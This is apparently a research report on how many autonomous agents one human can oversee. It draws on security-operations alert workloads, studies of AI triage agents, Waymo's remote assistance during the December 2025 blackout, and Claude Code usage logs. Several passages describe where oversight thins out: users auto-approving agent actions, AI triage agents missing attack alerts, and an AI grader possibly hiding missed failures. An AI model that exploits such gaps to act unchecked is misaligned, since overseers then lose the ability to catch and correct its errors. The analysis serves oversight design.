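The same ratio of workers to supervisors provides less oversight when the workers are AI agents that run continuously. Twelve employees on a 40-hour week do 480 hours of work, nearly all of it while their manager is also at work. Twelve agents running continuously do 2,016 hours, and a single overseer on a 40-hour week is on duty for less than a quarter of them. If a company reports one overseer for 12 agents, that ratio holds only during the overseer's working hours. Maintaining it throughout the week takes at least 4.2 full-time overseers, before allowing for holidays and sick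 leave.

Copies of an agent can share a fault that different people would not. Suppose a claims rule is ambiguous and each of 20 employees has an independent 5% chance of misreading it. On average one employee gets it wrong, and a colleague may notice. If 20 copies of an agent always read the rule the same way, there is a 5% chance that all of them misread it and a 95% chance that none do. The average is still one error, but in the worst case there are 20, and no copy has read the rule correctly and could notice the mistake.

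Shared faults are also easier to find if someone looks. An overseer who checks a single claim from one of these agents has in effect checked that rule for all 20, which is impossible with people. For such faults, the agent-to-overseer ratio is a weak indicator of risk, and regular sampling matters more. An overseer of real copies would still have to check more than one claim, because the same model can respond differently to different cases.

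The methods of the hospital studies apply better to AI oversight than their numbers do. *Nurse staffing and inpatient mortality in the English National Health Service* (Zaranko, Sanford and colleagues, 2022) analysed staffing and deaths by ward and day, and adjusted for lasting differences between wards. A company could do the same with hourly records of how many agents were running, how many overseers were on duty and which failures were later discovered. Comparing each team with itself at different ratios would remove the effect of fixed differences between teams.

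Such a study would need about 170,000 tasks at each ratio to compare two adjacent ratios reliably, if 2% of tasks fail and an additional agent per overseer raises the odds of failure by 7%, as an additional patient did in Pennsylvania. A hundred agents that each finish one task an hour around the clock would complete the tasks for one ratio in ten weeks. Finding out which tasks failed would be harder. A hospital learns of nearly every death, but a company may never discover an agent's silent mistakes, and it is likely to miss more of them when its overseers are busiest.

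## Workload data from security analysts

Many overseers of AI agents will mostly respond to alerts and requests from software, whereas hospital staff watch patients directly. Security analysts have worked from software alerts for decades. They form a security operations centre (SOC), a team that examines alerts about possible attacks on an organisation's computers. The software logs each alert, so researchers can compare the number that arrive with the number analysts have time to examine.

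### What an analyst does with an alert

Detection software raises an alert when activity on a computer or network matches a rule, such as one for repeated failed logins. A junior "tier 1" analyst usually looks at it first and either closes it or escalates it to someone more senior. Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, describe the steps in between, which two of them learned by working as analysts in a university's SOC. If the alert concerns a connection to an outside address, the analyst:

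1. checks whether security databases list the address as malicious;
2. searches the logs for the internal machine that communicated with it;
3. finds out which device was using that machine's network address at the time, and who owns it;
4. decides whether the activity was an attack, and writes a report.

Security analysts spend much of a shift copying values from one system into the next, and only a small fraction of it making judgements.

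Alerts caused by attacks take more work to investigate than other alerts. In *A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert Investigation Process*, Kersten, Beelen and colleagues (2025) observed five junior analysts at a commercial SOC during 400 investigations. The researchers had added traces of ten simulated attacks to the SOC's real data. The analysts looked at related alerts in only about half of their investigations. They took a median of eight actions to investigate an attack alert, twice as many as for other alerts, so a SOC that planned its staffing around the typical alert would be short of time during an attack.

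Like a security analyst investigating an alert, an overseer who receives a flagged action from an AI agent has to find out what the agent was doing and whether it had a good reason. Most flagged actions will probably be harmless, but missing a harmful one can do serious damage. In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) recall the 2013 attack on the American retailer Target. A new detection tool spotted malware designed to steal customers' card details, and a team in Bangalore escalated the alarm to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it.

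Security analysts' work differs from overseeing AI agents in two ways. Attackers try to avoid raising alerts, but an agent making an ordinary mistake does not. And a company can make an agent wait for approval, whereas a security alert usually describes something that has already happened. *From Hype to ROI* (Casoria, Araldo et al., 2026) cites an average "breakout time" of 48 minutes in 2024, the time intruders took to move from the first machine they entered to others. If an alert waits an hour in a queue, it may therefore be too late to contain the attack.

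### How many alerts arrive, and how many are real

Logs give the best figures. Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, analysed 115.6 million network alerts from the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA), a research centre in Illinois with nine people in its SOC. Between 2018 and 2020, NCSA received about 135,000 alerts a day. From December 2020 to July 2022 it received about 25,000 a day, and software dealt with 45% of these by itself, for instance by blocking the address responsible. That left about 13,800 a day for people. The alerts in the later period had these causes:

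| Cause | Share of alerts |
|---|---|
| Successful attack | 0.01% |
| Failed attack | 27% |
| Legitimate activity that matched a rule | 49% |
| Unknown | 24% |

The number of alerts is a poor measure of the number of attacks. Successful attacks produced 1,114 alerts in this period, and a single break-in in November 2021 seems to account for about 1,100 of them, mostly because the compromised server tried 1,069 times to log in to other machines. Network alerts could not have revealed 4 of the 11 successful attacks between 2018 and 2022. Similarly, a faulty AI agent could trigger the same flag a thousand times, while another agent's more serious mistake triggers none.

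*Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) discusses how even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose one event in 10,000 is an attack, and a detector catches 99% of attacks but flags 1% of harmless events. In a million events, it raises 99 correct alerts and about 10,000 false ones, so about 1% of its alerts are real. The same arithmetic applies to an automated monitor of AI agents if serious failures are rare.

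Survey estimates of security analysts' workload differ widely. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux* quotes FireEye's survey of senior executives at large enterprises. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) reports the figures from Vectra. TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) reports the figures from the Ponemon Institute, a research firm. The Microsoft and Omdia figure comes from Vectra AI's *Alert fatigue explained*.

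| Survey | Who paid for or ran it | Alerts a day | False alarms | Not investigated or acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FireEye, before 2022 | FireEye, a security company | Over 330 for 37% of respondents | 52% | – |
| Vectra, 2023 | Vectra, which sells detection software | 4,484 | 83% | 67% |
| Ponemon, 2026 | Crogl, which sells AI for SOCs | 4,330 | – | 63% |
| Microsoft and Omdia, 2026 | Microsoft, which sells security software | – | 46% | – |

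The differences arise partly because organisations count alerts at different stages. NCSA's software combines a scan of many machines into one alert, which gives a daily total of 25,000 for its network over the later period of 578 days. The total would be about 86,000 if the software counted each scanned machine separately, and it is 13,800 after automatic blocking.

People also disagree about what counts as a false alarm. One of the 21 practitioners whom Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed said that "99% of the alarms we generate are false positives". Most were "benign triggers", where the rule worked correctly but the activity was legitimate. For example, a furniture seller set off an alarm every time it sold a drop-leaf table, because "drop table" is also a command that attackers use to delete data. The SOC could not switch the rule off, because a real attack would look the same. At NCSA,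 the share of false alarms could be 49% if only benign triggers count as false, or 99.99% if everything except successful attacks does.

Averages can mislead too, because a few very large organisations raise them. Casoria and colleagues found no standard benchmark for alert volume and worked with a median of about 100 a day and a maximum near 1,000. Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 practitioners and found that 45% received fewer than 5,000 alerts a day, but some received more than 100,000. Companies that sell automation benefit from large numbers, so their figures, though not necessarily wrong, deserve less weight than the logs and academic studies.

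### How many alerts fit into a shift

*AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), a TandemTrace-sponsored paper from the cybersecurity training institute SANS, calculates that an organisation with 4,500 alerts a day would need nearly 94 analysts working without breaks to give each alert ten minutes. At that rate, an analyst could handle 48 alerts in an eight-hour shift, or about 34 at 70% utilisation, the level above which operators in earlier experiments performed worse.

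| Alerts a day | Where the figure comes from | Analysts needed each day at 70% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Median used by Casoria and colleagues | 3 |
| 1,000 | Their approximate maximum | 30 |
| 4,330 | Ponemon survey | 129 |
| 13,764 | NCSA after automatic blocking | 410 |

The average organisation in the Ponemon survey had seven people for its 4,330 alerts. If all seven worked on the same day, they could spend ten minutes on each of about 235 alerts, or 5% of the total. NCSA's nine people could cover 2% of theirs. The teams would have to automate the review of the remaining 95% to 98%, check them much more quickly or ignore them.

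Respondents to the Ponemon survey said they investigated 37% of their alerts, or about 1,600 a day. Even if the seven analysts never took a break, they would have only two minutes per alert. Many of these investigations must therefore be brief, or software must do much of the investigating.

The ten-minute figure is an assumption. In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023), participants took an average of 16 to 21 seconds to judge simulated alarms with all the relevant facts on one page. At 21 seconds each, an analyst at 70% utilisation could judge more than 900 in a shift. The simulated alarms were much simpler than most real ones, but the gap shows how much the time per alarm depends on whether the analyst has to collect the evidence. Kersten and colleagues later gave four other analysts a tool that collected some of the evidence and listed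 the remaining steps. They gathered the relevant information about attacks in significantly fewer actions.

Analysts can also deal with many alerts at once when the alerts share a cause. One investigation of the captured NCSA server would explain all 1,069 of its login alerts. This is probably how small teams cope with volumes that seem impossible. A count of alerts per analyst overstates the work in these cases, just as a count of agents per overseer does when many agents have the same problem.

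*SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025), sponsored by the software company Elastic, reports that 79% of SOCs operate around the clock and that the most common team size is 2 to 10 people. Staffing one desk all week takes 4.2 full-time employees, so a team of seven has fewer than two people on duty on average.

Many analysts are new to the job. Casoria and colleagues cite a figure that 70% of analysts with less than five years' experience leave within three years. Crowley's respondents most often gave 3 to 5 years as the usual tenure, which may be higher because it includes senior staff. In the same survey, 62% said their organisation did too little to keep its best people. When analysts leave, their knowledge of what is normal on the network goes with them. The analysts whom Banstola and colleagues studied closed 15 similar alerts about hidden connections as harmless because they knew students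 often set up such connections, whereas a newcomer would have to investigate or ask.

### Whether analysts miss more when false alarms increase

In the controlled experiment, 52 volunteers, recruited mainly from computing courses and a university's security office, each judged 50 alarms about suspicious logins. Half of the alarms were false for one group, and 86% were false for the other.

| Result | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
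|---|---|---|
| Median share of real attacks escalated | 83% | 86% |
| Mean share of real attacks escalated | 78% | 69% |
| Median share of escalations that were real attacks | 80% | 33% |
| Median time for all alarms | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |
| Mean share of all decisions that were correct | 75% | 76% |

The difference in attacks caught was not statistically significant. The second group had only seven real attacks to find, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate decline.

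Most of the fall in precision from 80% to 33% could occur without any change in judgement, because a larger share of the second group's alarms were harmless. Someone who escalates 85% of attacks and 20% of harmless alarms would have a precision of 81% in the first group and 41% in the second. The second group's extra time is stronger evidence that false alarms add to the workload, since both groups had the same number of alarms. A reviewer whose alerts become less reliable may therefore be able to handle fewer of them, even if they catch as many attacks.

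People seem to get worse at detecting attacks when real ones are very rare. The paper on the controlled experiment cites a 2018 study by Sawyer and Hancock, in which people became worse at recognising malicious emails only when 99% of the emails were harmless. It also cites a 2012 experiment by Dutt and colleagues, who trained one group on alarms of which 52% were real and another on alarms of which 12% were real. When both groups then judged the same alarms, the first group caught more attacks and raised fewer false alarms. Practice on planted attacks might therefore help analysts, or overseers of AI agents, who rarely see a real one.

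These experiments varied the share of real attacks but not the number of alerts per person. The closest evidence on staffing comes from NCSA's records of about 90 attacks with known times. Attacks began more often outside working hours, but the SOC discovered most of them during working hours, especially between 8 and 10 in the morning. Discoveries were most common on Mondays and least common on Sundays. The SOC runs day and night but has fewer people on duty outside working hours, so the pattern is consistent with slower detection when fewer people are watching. Users who might report a problem are also more likely to be at work during the day, which could also explain the pattern.

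There is more evidence about how analysts feel, but it does not show whether they miss attacks. In the survey by Alahmadi and colleagues, 12 of the 20 practitioners agreed that most detection systems produce an overwhelming number of alerts. Yet the two groups in the controlled experiment gave similar ratings for mental demand and frustration, although one took 40% longer. Feelings of overload may build up only over weeks, too slowly to appear in a session of under an hour. These feelings may still matter for safety if they cause experienced people to leave.

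Analysts can also make correct decisions despite weak reasoning. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, showed 12 SOC employees real alarms from their own workplace. The employees were right in 83% of cases but could rarely give a correct justification. Familiarity may be enough for common alerts, but it is less likely to help with a new kind of attack.

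### What AI triage has changed

AI agents now do some of this first-look work, which SOC staff call triage. Banstola and colleagues built an agent that collects evidence and drafts a report. They then analysed 108 tickets for which six experienced analysts chose to use it between April and July 2026. They estimate that it saved its heaviest users 30% to 50% of their time per ticket. The estimate relies on the analysts' own reports of how long manual work took, which people often misjudge, as METR's trial with software developers showed.

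If the saving is real, a ten-minute alert would take five to seven minutes, and an analyst could handle 48 to 67 a day instead of 34. Seven analysts would then cover 8% to 11% of the alerts in the Ponemon survey, up from 5%. Faster human review alone would not come close to clearing such a backlog.

The analysts used at least some of the agent's text in 91% of tickets but kept its verdict in only 67%. Most changes replaced "uncertain" with "benign". However, the published counts imply that analysts accepted all 38 of the agent's "benign" verdicts. Missed attacks would be among those 38 tickets, but the study cannot show whether there were any because nobody independently checked the tickets. Adding simulated attacks, as Kersten and colleagues did, would help answer this.

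*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 1,247 alerts with known causes. Five common designs missed 40% to 70% of the attack alerts. When an agent's searches found no records, it often treated this as evidence that nothing was wrong. Asking an agent to review its own decision made results worse. In one design, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 correct ones wrong.

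The researchers then built a system in which one agent proposes a decision, another challenges it, and a third judges between them and can demand more evidence. It missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to people, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the other designs.

The good and bad results both depend heavily on the sample. Two web-server rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts, and no harmless activity in the sample triggered either rule. Escalating every alert from those two rules and closing the rest would have missed five attack alerts, while the new system missed seven. Almost all the attack alerts came from scans for weaknesses. The SOC that Kersten and colleagues studied dismisses failed attacks on public-facing machines, so human analysts might deliberately close some of the alerts that this test counts as misses.

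Still, the new system shows how much accurate filtering could reduce staffing. It wrongly escalated about 12 of the 1,022 harmless alerts, or 1.2%. At that rate, NCSA's 13,764 daily alerts would produce about 160 escalations. At ten minutes each, these would require five analysts instead of 410. But on most days all 160 would be false alarms, and people are probably worst at spotting real attacks when they are so rare. NCSA's alerts are also more varied than the test sample, so the error rate there could be much higher.

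Many security operations centres (SOCs) have yet to reorganise their work around AI. In commercially sponsored surveys of 444 SOC staff and 69 executives, SANS (2026) found that 79% of SOCs use AI or machine learning but only 36% have made it part of a defined workflow. An earlier study, cited by Banstola and colleagues, recorded 3,090 questions that 45 analysts asked an AI model over ten months. That is about seven questions per analyst per month, far too few to cover every alert.

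Good data are still lacking on whether teams have shrunk or taken on more alerts. Infosecurity Magazine's *Staffing Is Top SOC Challenge Even as AI Proliferates, Says SANS* reports that staffing remained the main challenge in the SANS survey, which suggests that AI has not left most teams with people to spare. Teams that leave most alerts unexamined would also have good reason to spend any time saved on the backlog.

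Cost may push companies towards less human review. Casoria and colleagues simulated the finances of AI in SOCs and found that most arrangements lost money, partly because people had to check the output and redo faulty work. For the most accurate models, full autonomy raised the upfront investment that a SOC could justify from about 10% of its normal operating costs to between 80% and 90%. Eliminating the cost of redoing faulty work raised it only to 20%. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) reports interviews with 25 SOC practitioners, who said that as they delegated more to AI, they worried less about false alarms and more about missing attacks by relying on it too much.

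## Robotaxi and delivery-drone fleets with remote staff

Few operators of autonomous machines publish both their fleet size and the number of people on duty to support it. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, published both figures in February 2026. It had previously kept such numbers confidential, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo just revealed a crucial statistic for scaling its technology*. Two months earlier, many of its cars had needed help at once during a power cut in San Francisco.

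### How Waymo's remote assistance works

A Waymo car drives itself, and nobody follows its progress from a control room. When its software encounters an ambiguous situation, such as an obstacle in the road, it sends a question to a remote assistant. The assistant replies with information or advice, such as a path around the obstacle, which the software can use or reject. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) contrasts this with aircraft dispatch, in which a dispatcher monitors each flight throughout.

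Waymo gave more detail in a letter to Senator Edward Markey (2026), who was investigating remote assistance. Each exchange typically lasts seconds. The assistant then returns to a shared pool and takes the next request from any car. The car's software usually resolves the problem before an assistant answers. A specialist team in the United States handles collisions, police and towing.

Most of these assistants are only partly overseers, because they can help a car that requests help but aren't responsible for spotting problems in cars that don't. If the software handles a situation wrongly without flagging uncertainty, the assistants may never find out.

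Remote assistants can also give wrong advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the report on the investigation by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites a finding by federal accident investigators that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after an assistant gave it incorrect information. The software did not reject the advice, although Waymo presents its ability to do so as a safeguard. Markey's office asks whether the assistant had a US driving licence or saw outdated information. It does not mention workload, so assigning fewer cars to each assistant might not have prevented the error.

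### What 43 vehicles per person means

On 17 February 2026, Waymo had 3,000 vehicles and about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any given time, or about 43 vehicles per assistant. Its cars drove over four million miles and provided over 400,000 rides a week. Seventy assistants on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, so each staff hour supported about 340 miles and 34 rides.

The number of cars on the road per assistant is lower, because some of the fleet is always charging, being cleaned or repaired, or parked for lack of passengers. Four million miles a week is about 23,800 miles an hour. If cars average 15 miles an hour while in service, about 1,600 are on the road at a time, or 23 per assistant. At 20 miles an hour, the ratio would be 17. These speeds are assumptions, and the true ratio also varies with demand over the day. Assistants can take only the kinds of request Waymo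 has certified them for, so fewer than 70 may be available for a particular problem.

None of these ratios shows how busy the assistants are. If each request took 30 seconds of a person's time, 70 assistants who were busy 10% of the time would handle 840 requests an hour, or one for every 28 miles driven, while at 70% they would handle one for every four miles. Waymo has not disclosed the request rate, so the published figures are consistent with either.

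The fleet has grown since then. Mario Herger, who writes a blog about self-driving cars, put it at 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles in October (*Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*, 2026). Waymo does not appear to have published a newer staff count. If 70 people were still on duty, the ratio would be between 57 and 64 vehicles per person. Keeping it at 43 would take between 93 and 105 people.

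Waymo told Markey that software improvements have materially reduced requests per mile and that it expects this to continue. The ratio could therefore rise without making the assistants busier on an ordinary day.

### The blackout of 20 December 2025

A fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote assistant a request to confirm that it is safe to cross, then wait for a reply. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment. The checks had worked in smaller outages.

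Waymo (2026) and the *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), both filed with the California Public Utilities Commission, describe what happened. SFMTA wrote its comments on behalf of itself and the city's emergency services.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From noon | Some traffic lights go dark, and Waymo's cars have no notable trouble crossing |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reaching the substation find a Waymo car blocking traffic and have to move it |
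| About 3 p.m. | Waymo begins returning cars to depots because its own facilities have lost power; around this time, city dispatchers start calling its emergency hotline |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal, and answers slow down |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out; a stalled Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes |
| 5:43 p.m. | A dispatcher calls about a Waymo car blocking a street near a fire; ten minutes later, a dispatcher is still on hold |
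| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives its largest number of reports about self-driving cars |

Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of the cars were in the affected area at some point, and they made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and counted under state rules as needing outside help. That averages about two stops per car, so SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, was counting stops when it wrote of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Waymo points out that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. More than 96% ended when the car drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the car in at least 63 cases.

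Most crossings therefore went well, and the harm came from the others failing close together. The city identified 42 incidents involving self-driving cars, up from six the previous Saturday, and considers this an undercount because its staff were busy with the emergency. One stalled car delayed a public transport vehicle by 41 minutes.

The surge also made it harder for the city to reach anyone who could move the cars. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually phoned Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to leave the roads. Waymo later said the surge in requests had slowed its responses to both its cars and hotline callers.

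### Why an average ratio hides a surge

This can happen without any change in the ratio, as an example with invented request rates shows. Seventy assistants support 1,600 cars on the road, or about 23 each. Each car sends one request every 30 minutes, and each request takes half a minute to answer. The assistants receive about 53 requests a minute and could answer 140, so the oversight load is 0.38 and cars hardly wait.

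A blackout then hits the district where 400 of the cars are driving, and each of them needs a confirmation after every two minutes of driving. These cars would send 200 requests a minute if none had to wait for a reply, and the other 1,200 cars send 40. The load rises to 1.7, while the ratio stays at 23 cars per person.

Waiting cars send no new requests, so the queue levels off. The assistants answer 140 requests a minute, of which about 102 come from the blackout district. Each car there gets an answer roughly every 3.9 minutes, after two minutes of driving and 1.9 minutes of waiting. At any moment, about 195 of the 400 cars are standing at junctions. The average stop is shorter than two minutes, so many of these stops would not appear in California's count.

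To bring the load down to 0.7, the company would need 171 assistants at once. If the surge lasted one hour and the load was 0.38 for the rest of a 30-day month, the monthly average would still round to 0.38, so the surge would not show in the company's monthly figures.

Real delays can be worse than a staff shortage alone would cause. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggests that delays can spiral if a company sorts and assigns excess requests poorly. He also noticed that some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking others. In such a jam, a remote assistant who answers requests in order of arrival may advise a car that cannot move until another one does.

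### Waymo's remedy and its critics

Waymo's main remedy reduces the number of requests. A Waymo director told city supervisors in March that the company can now mark a region as blacked out, and that cars there "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark traffic lights (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). An internal alert also warns staff when requests about dark lights suddenly increase. In the example above, dropping the confirmations would return the load to 0.38 without extra staff.

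The drawback is the loss of a human check when the streets are most chaotic. The loss may be small if assistants nearly always told the cars to go ahead. Waymo does not appear to have published how often assistants told a car to wait, which would show how useful the check was.

The change also helps only with dark signals. On 4 July 2026, Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco (Popa, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*). In November, Waymo tracked a storm before it flooded streets, and reduced its fleet before pausing the service (The Machine Record, *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*). One car still blocked a flooded junction. Reducing the fleet lowers the ratio before a surge arrives, but a company can't do this for events it can't forecast, such as earthquakes.

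Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that Waymo's problems during the blackout looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. He thinks Waymo could not help so many cars at once and should have suspended service as soon as they had trouble. He also argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* that regulators should now demand proof that robotaxi companies can cope with an earthquake.

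Missy Cummings, whose experiments with missile and drone operators helped establish the 70% threshold, wants the federal government to regulate remote operations and make sure backup staff are available for a catastrophic failure. She and Koopman favour additional permits for fleets above a certain size.

The record largely supports Koopman. Before the blackout, during an emergency in June 2025, city dispatchers spent 38 minutes on calls to Waymo without getting an effective response until the mayor sent a text message. On the day of the blackout, firefighters had to move a car more than two and a half hours before the surge that Waymo describes. The Voice of San Francisco reported that a Waymo manager told the supervisors the company did not stop immediately because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations. That justifies finishing trips in progress, but it does not explain why Waymo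 kept the service open to new passengers for almost an hour after requests surged.

Outsiders still cannot judge whether Waymo has enough staff for the next surge. According to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026), the company withheld the number of stalled cars at a regulator's conference in January. It released the number of stops three weeks later. At the March hearing, it declined to say how long the cars had obstructed traffic, what its ratio of remote operators to vehicles was, or when it would increase capacity.

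### What other companies disclosed

Markey wrote to seven companies in February 2026. All seven refused to say how often their remote staff intervene. One reply, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), came from the self-driving truck company Aurora. The replies give the following details about staff and workload.

| Company | What remote staff do | What it disclosed about staffing or workload |
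|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Advise trucks on request | 12-hour shifts; trucks must stay safe if nobody answers |
| May Mobility | Approve or suggest manoeuvres | A "relatively small number" of staff; a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked |
| Motional | Approve or suggest paths | Unusual static obstacles fell from about 90% of interactions in 2022 to 6% |
| Nuro | Advise on request | No figures for staff or requests |
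| Tesla | Answer a queue of requests; as a last resort, drive a car at up to 10 mph | 7.5 hours of active work per shift |
| Waymo | Advise on request | About 70 on duty for over 3,000 vehicles |
| Zoox | Monitor the fleet and advise on request | Tracks how busy staff are, and limits the fleet if necessary |

Only Waymo gave the number of people on duty. In the same letter, it classed its operator-to-vehicle ratio as confidential, although anyone can calculate a ratio from its published figures. It may have meant the ratios for particular cities and hours, which would be much more informative.

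Amazon's Zoox comes closest to managing the oversight load directly. It monitors in real time how busy its assistants are and, if necessary, brings in more staff, transfers work to another centre or reduces the number of robotaxis available. It did not disclose how busy assistants must be before it takes these steps.

Aurora requires that a truck remain safe when nobody at the remote centre answers, for example by pulling off the motorway. If this works, a long queue at the centre delays freight but does not endanger anyone. A robotaxi that waits at a junction for remote help delays everyone behind it, including ambulances.

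Markey's office argues that frequent interventions would undermine the companies' claims of autonomy, and that hiding the numbers leaves regulators unable to judge the risk. The second argument is stronger, because a raw count of requests could mislead. Waymo's software sometimes requests advice even when it could confidently proceed, and it often continues before the answer arrives. Counts would be easier to compare if they included only requests that a person had to resolve before the vehicle could move.

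The office also criticises differences in signal delay, including Waymo's median of 250 milliseconds for staff in the Philippines and 150 for those in the United States. Such delays matter when a person steers a vehicle remotely, but when staff advise a stationary car, a tenth of a second is trivial next to the minutes some cars spent waiting during the blackout.

### Limits on the ratio and proof of capacity

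China's Ministry of Transport issued trial guidelines in late 2023 that allow fully autonomous taxis to use remote safety operators in designated areas, with the city government's consent, and require at least one operator for every three vehicles. Human Progress, a Cato Institute website, attributes the requirement to concerns about traffic safety and taxi drivers' jobs, and reports that it has since loosened. A ratio set partly to protect jobs may be stricter than safety requires, so the Chinese figure is weak evidence about how many cars one person can oversee.

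A rule requiring one operator for every three cars would put about 530 people on duty, instead of 70, for the 1,600 Waymo vehicles that may be on the road at a time. The extra staff would have helped in the blackout. But the rule would require just as many people if the cars became ten times more reliable, and three cars in serious trouble could still be too many for one person.

Under Part 107, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rules for small commercial drones, a pilot may fly only one aircraft at a time. An operator who wants one person to fly several has to apply for a waiver and satisfy the FAA that the operation will be safe.

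The FAA's proposed Part 108, published in August 2025, would make such supervision routine for drones that fly beyond the operator's sight. Software would do most of the flying, and a "flight coordinator" could oversee several aircraft at once. A delivery company could run up to 100 active drones under a relatively simple permit, but a larger fleet would need a certificate, which involves closer FAA scrutiny. Koopman and Cummings want a similar step up in scrutiny for larger robotaxi fleets.

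Part 108 is not yet in force, so the limit of one aircraft per pilot still applies to drones under Part 107. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the final rule had been under White House review since July and was still there on 3 December 2026, four days before its legal deadline.

No federal standards govern remote assistance for American robotaxis, according to Markey's office. California reviews companies' plans instead. In August 2026, the California Public Utilities Commission approved Waymo's updated passenger safety plan as the company expanded its service area and introduced a new vehicle (*Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026). The state also regulates response times. At the March hearing, San Francisco supervisor Bilal Mahmood said the law requires a response within 30 seconds, but the wait on Waymo's hotline was about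 50 minutes.

A limit on response time addresses the risk more directly than a limit on the ratio, because a company can meet it by adding staff or by reducing requests for help. But a company could respond within 30 seconds on every ordinary day and still fail in a blackout. San Francisco has therefore asked the state to require emergency plans that grow with each company's fleet, and to have companies test those plans in exercises with city agencies. An exercise with several hundred stalled cars would show how many extra people a company can bring in and how quickly.

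## Records of AI agents at work

No company appears to have published fleet and staff numbers like Waymo's for AI agents that write code, handle claims or use websites. The available records are usage logs, surveys of developers, accounts of a few large projects and incident reports. They contain more information on how closely people supervise each agent than on how many agents each person supervises.

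### How closely people watch a coding agent

The most detailed logs come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses how people used it in late 2025 and early 2026. A "turn" in these logs starts when the agent begins work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn stayed close to 45 seconds, and only the longest turns grew longer. The length that one turn in a thousand exceeded rose from about 25 minutes in late September to 45 minutes by early January.

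Turns of such different lengths allow very different ratios of agents to people. By the fan-out formula, a user who needs 30 seconds to read the result of a 45-second turn and give the next instruction can keep 2.5 agents busy. With 45-minute turns and five-minute reviews, the same user could keep 10 busy. Typical use in these logs was therefore closer to two or three agents per person than to ten. This is consistent with the interviews for ParallelPilot, in which most developers said they ran two to four agents at a time.

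By default, Claude Code asks for permission before each action, but users can let it approve everything automatically. As users gain experience, they approve less by hand and interrupt more:

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% | About 9% |

Anthropic interprets this as people no longer approving each action, and instead watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the company acknowledges that experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more input. An interruption shows that someone was watching at that moment, but interruptions don't measure how many errors people missed. Only 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.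 If the same shares hold for experienced users, they supply context or corrections in about 3 turns out of 100.

Manual approval may not have been much of a safeguard either. Users approve 93% of permission requests, according to an Anthropic figure cited by the security newsletter Resilient Cyber. Careful users would also approve most requests if nearly all were harmless, so we cannot infer carelessness from this rate without knowing how many requests should have been refused. The programmer Simon Willison nonetheless thinks that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not make them behave safely, and prefers Claude Code's newer "auto mode", which replaces most of these requests with automatic checks.

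The agent also stops on its own, and on complex tasks it does so more often than users interrupt it. It most often stops to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and another 11% of stops are to get approval or confirmation. The agent asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Harder work therefore raises the escalation rate in the load formula, so a person who can supervise six agents on simple tasks might manage only three on complex ones. Anthropic cautions that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or fail to stop when it should.

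Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. If each intervention took the same time as before, one person could supervise about 64% more sessions with the same effort. But an AI model judged which tasks succeeded. If it missed failures, part of the drop may be due to staff not intervening when they should have.

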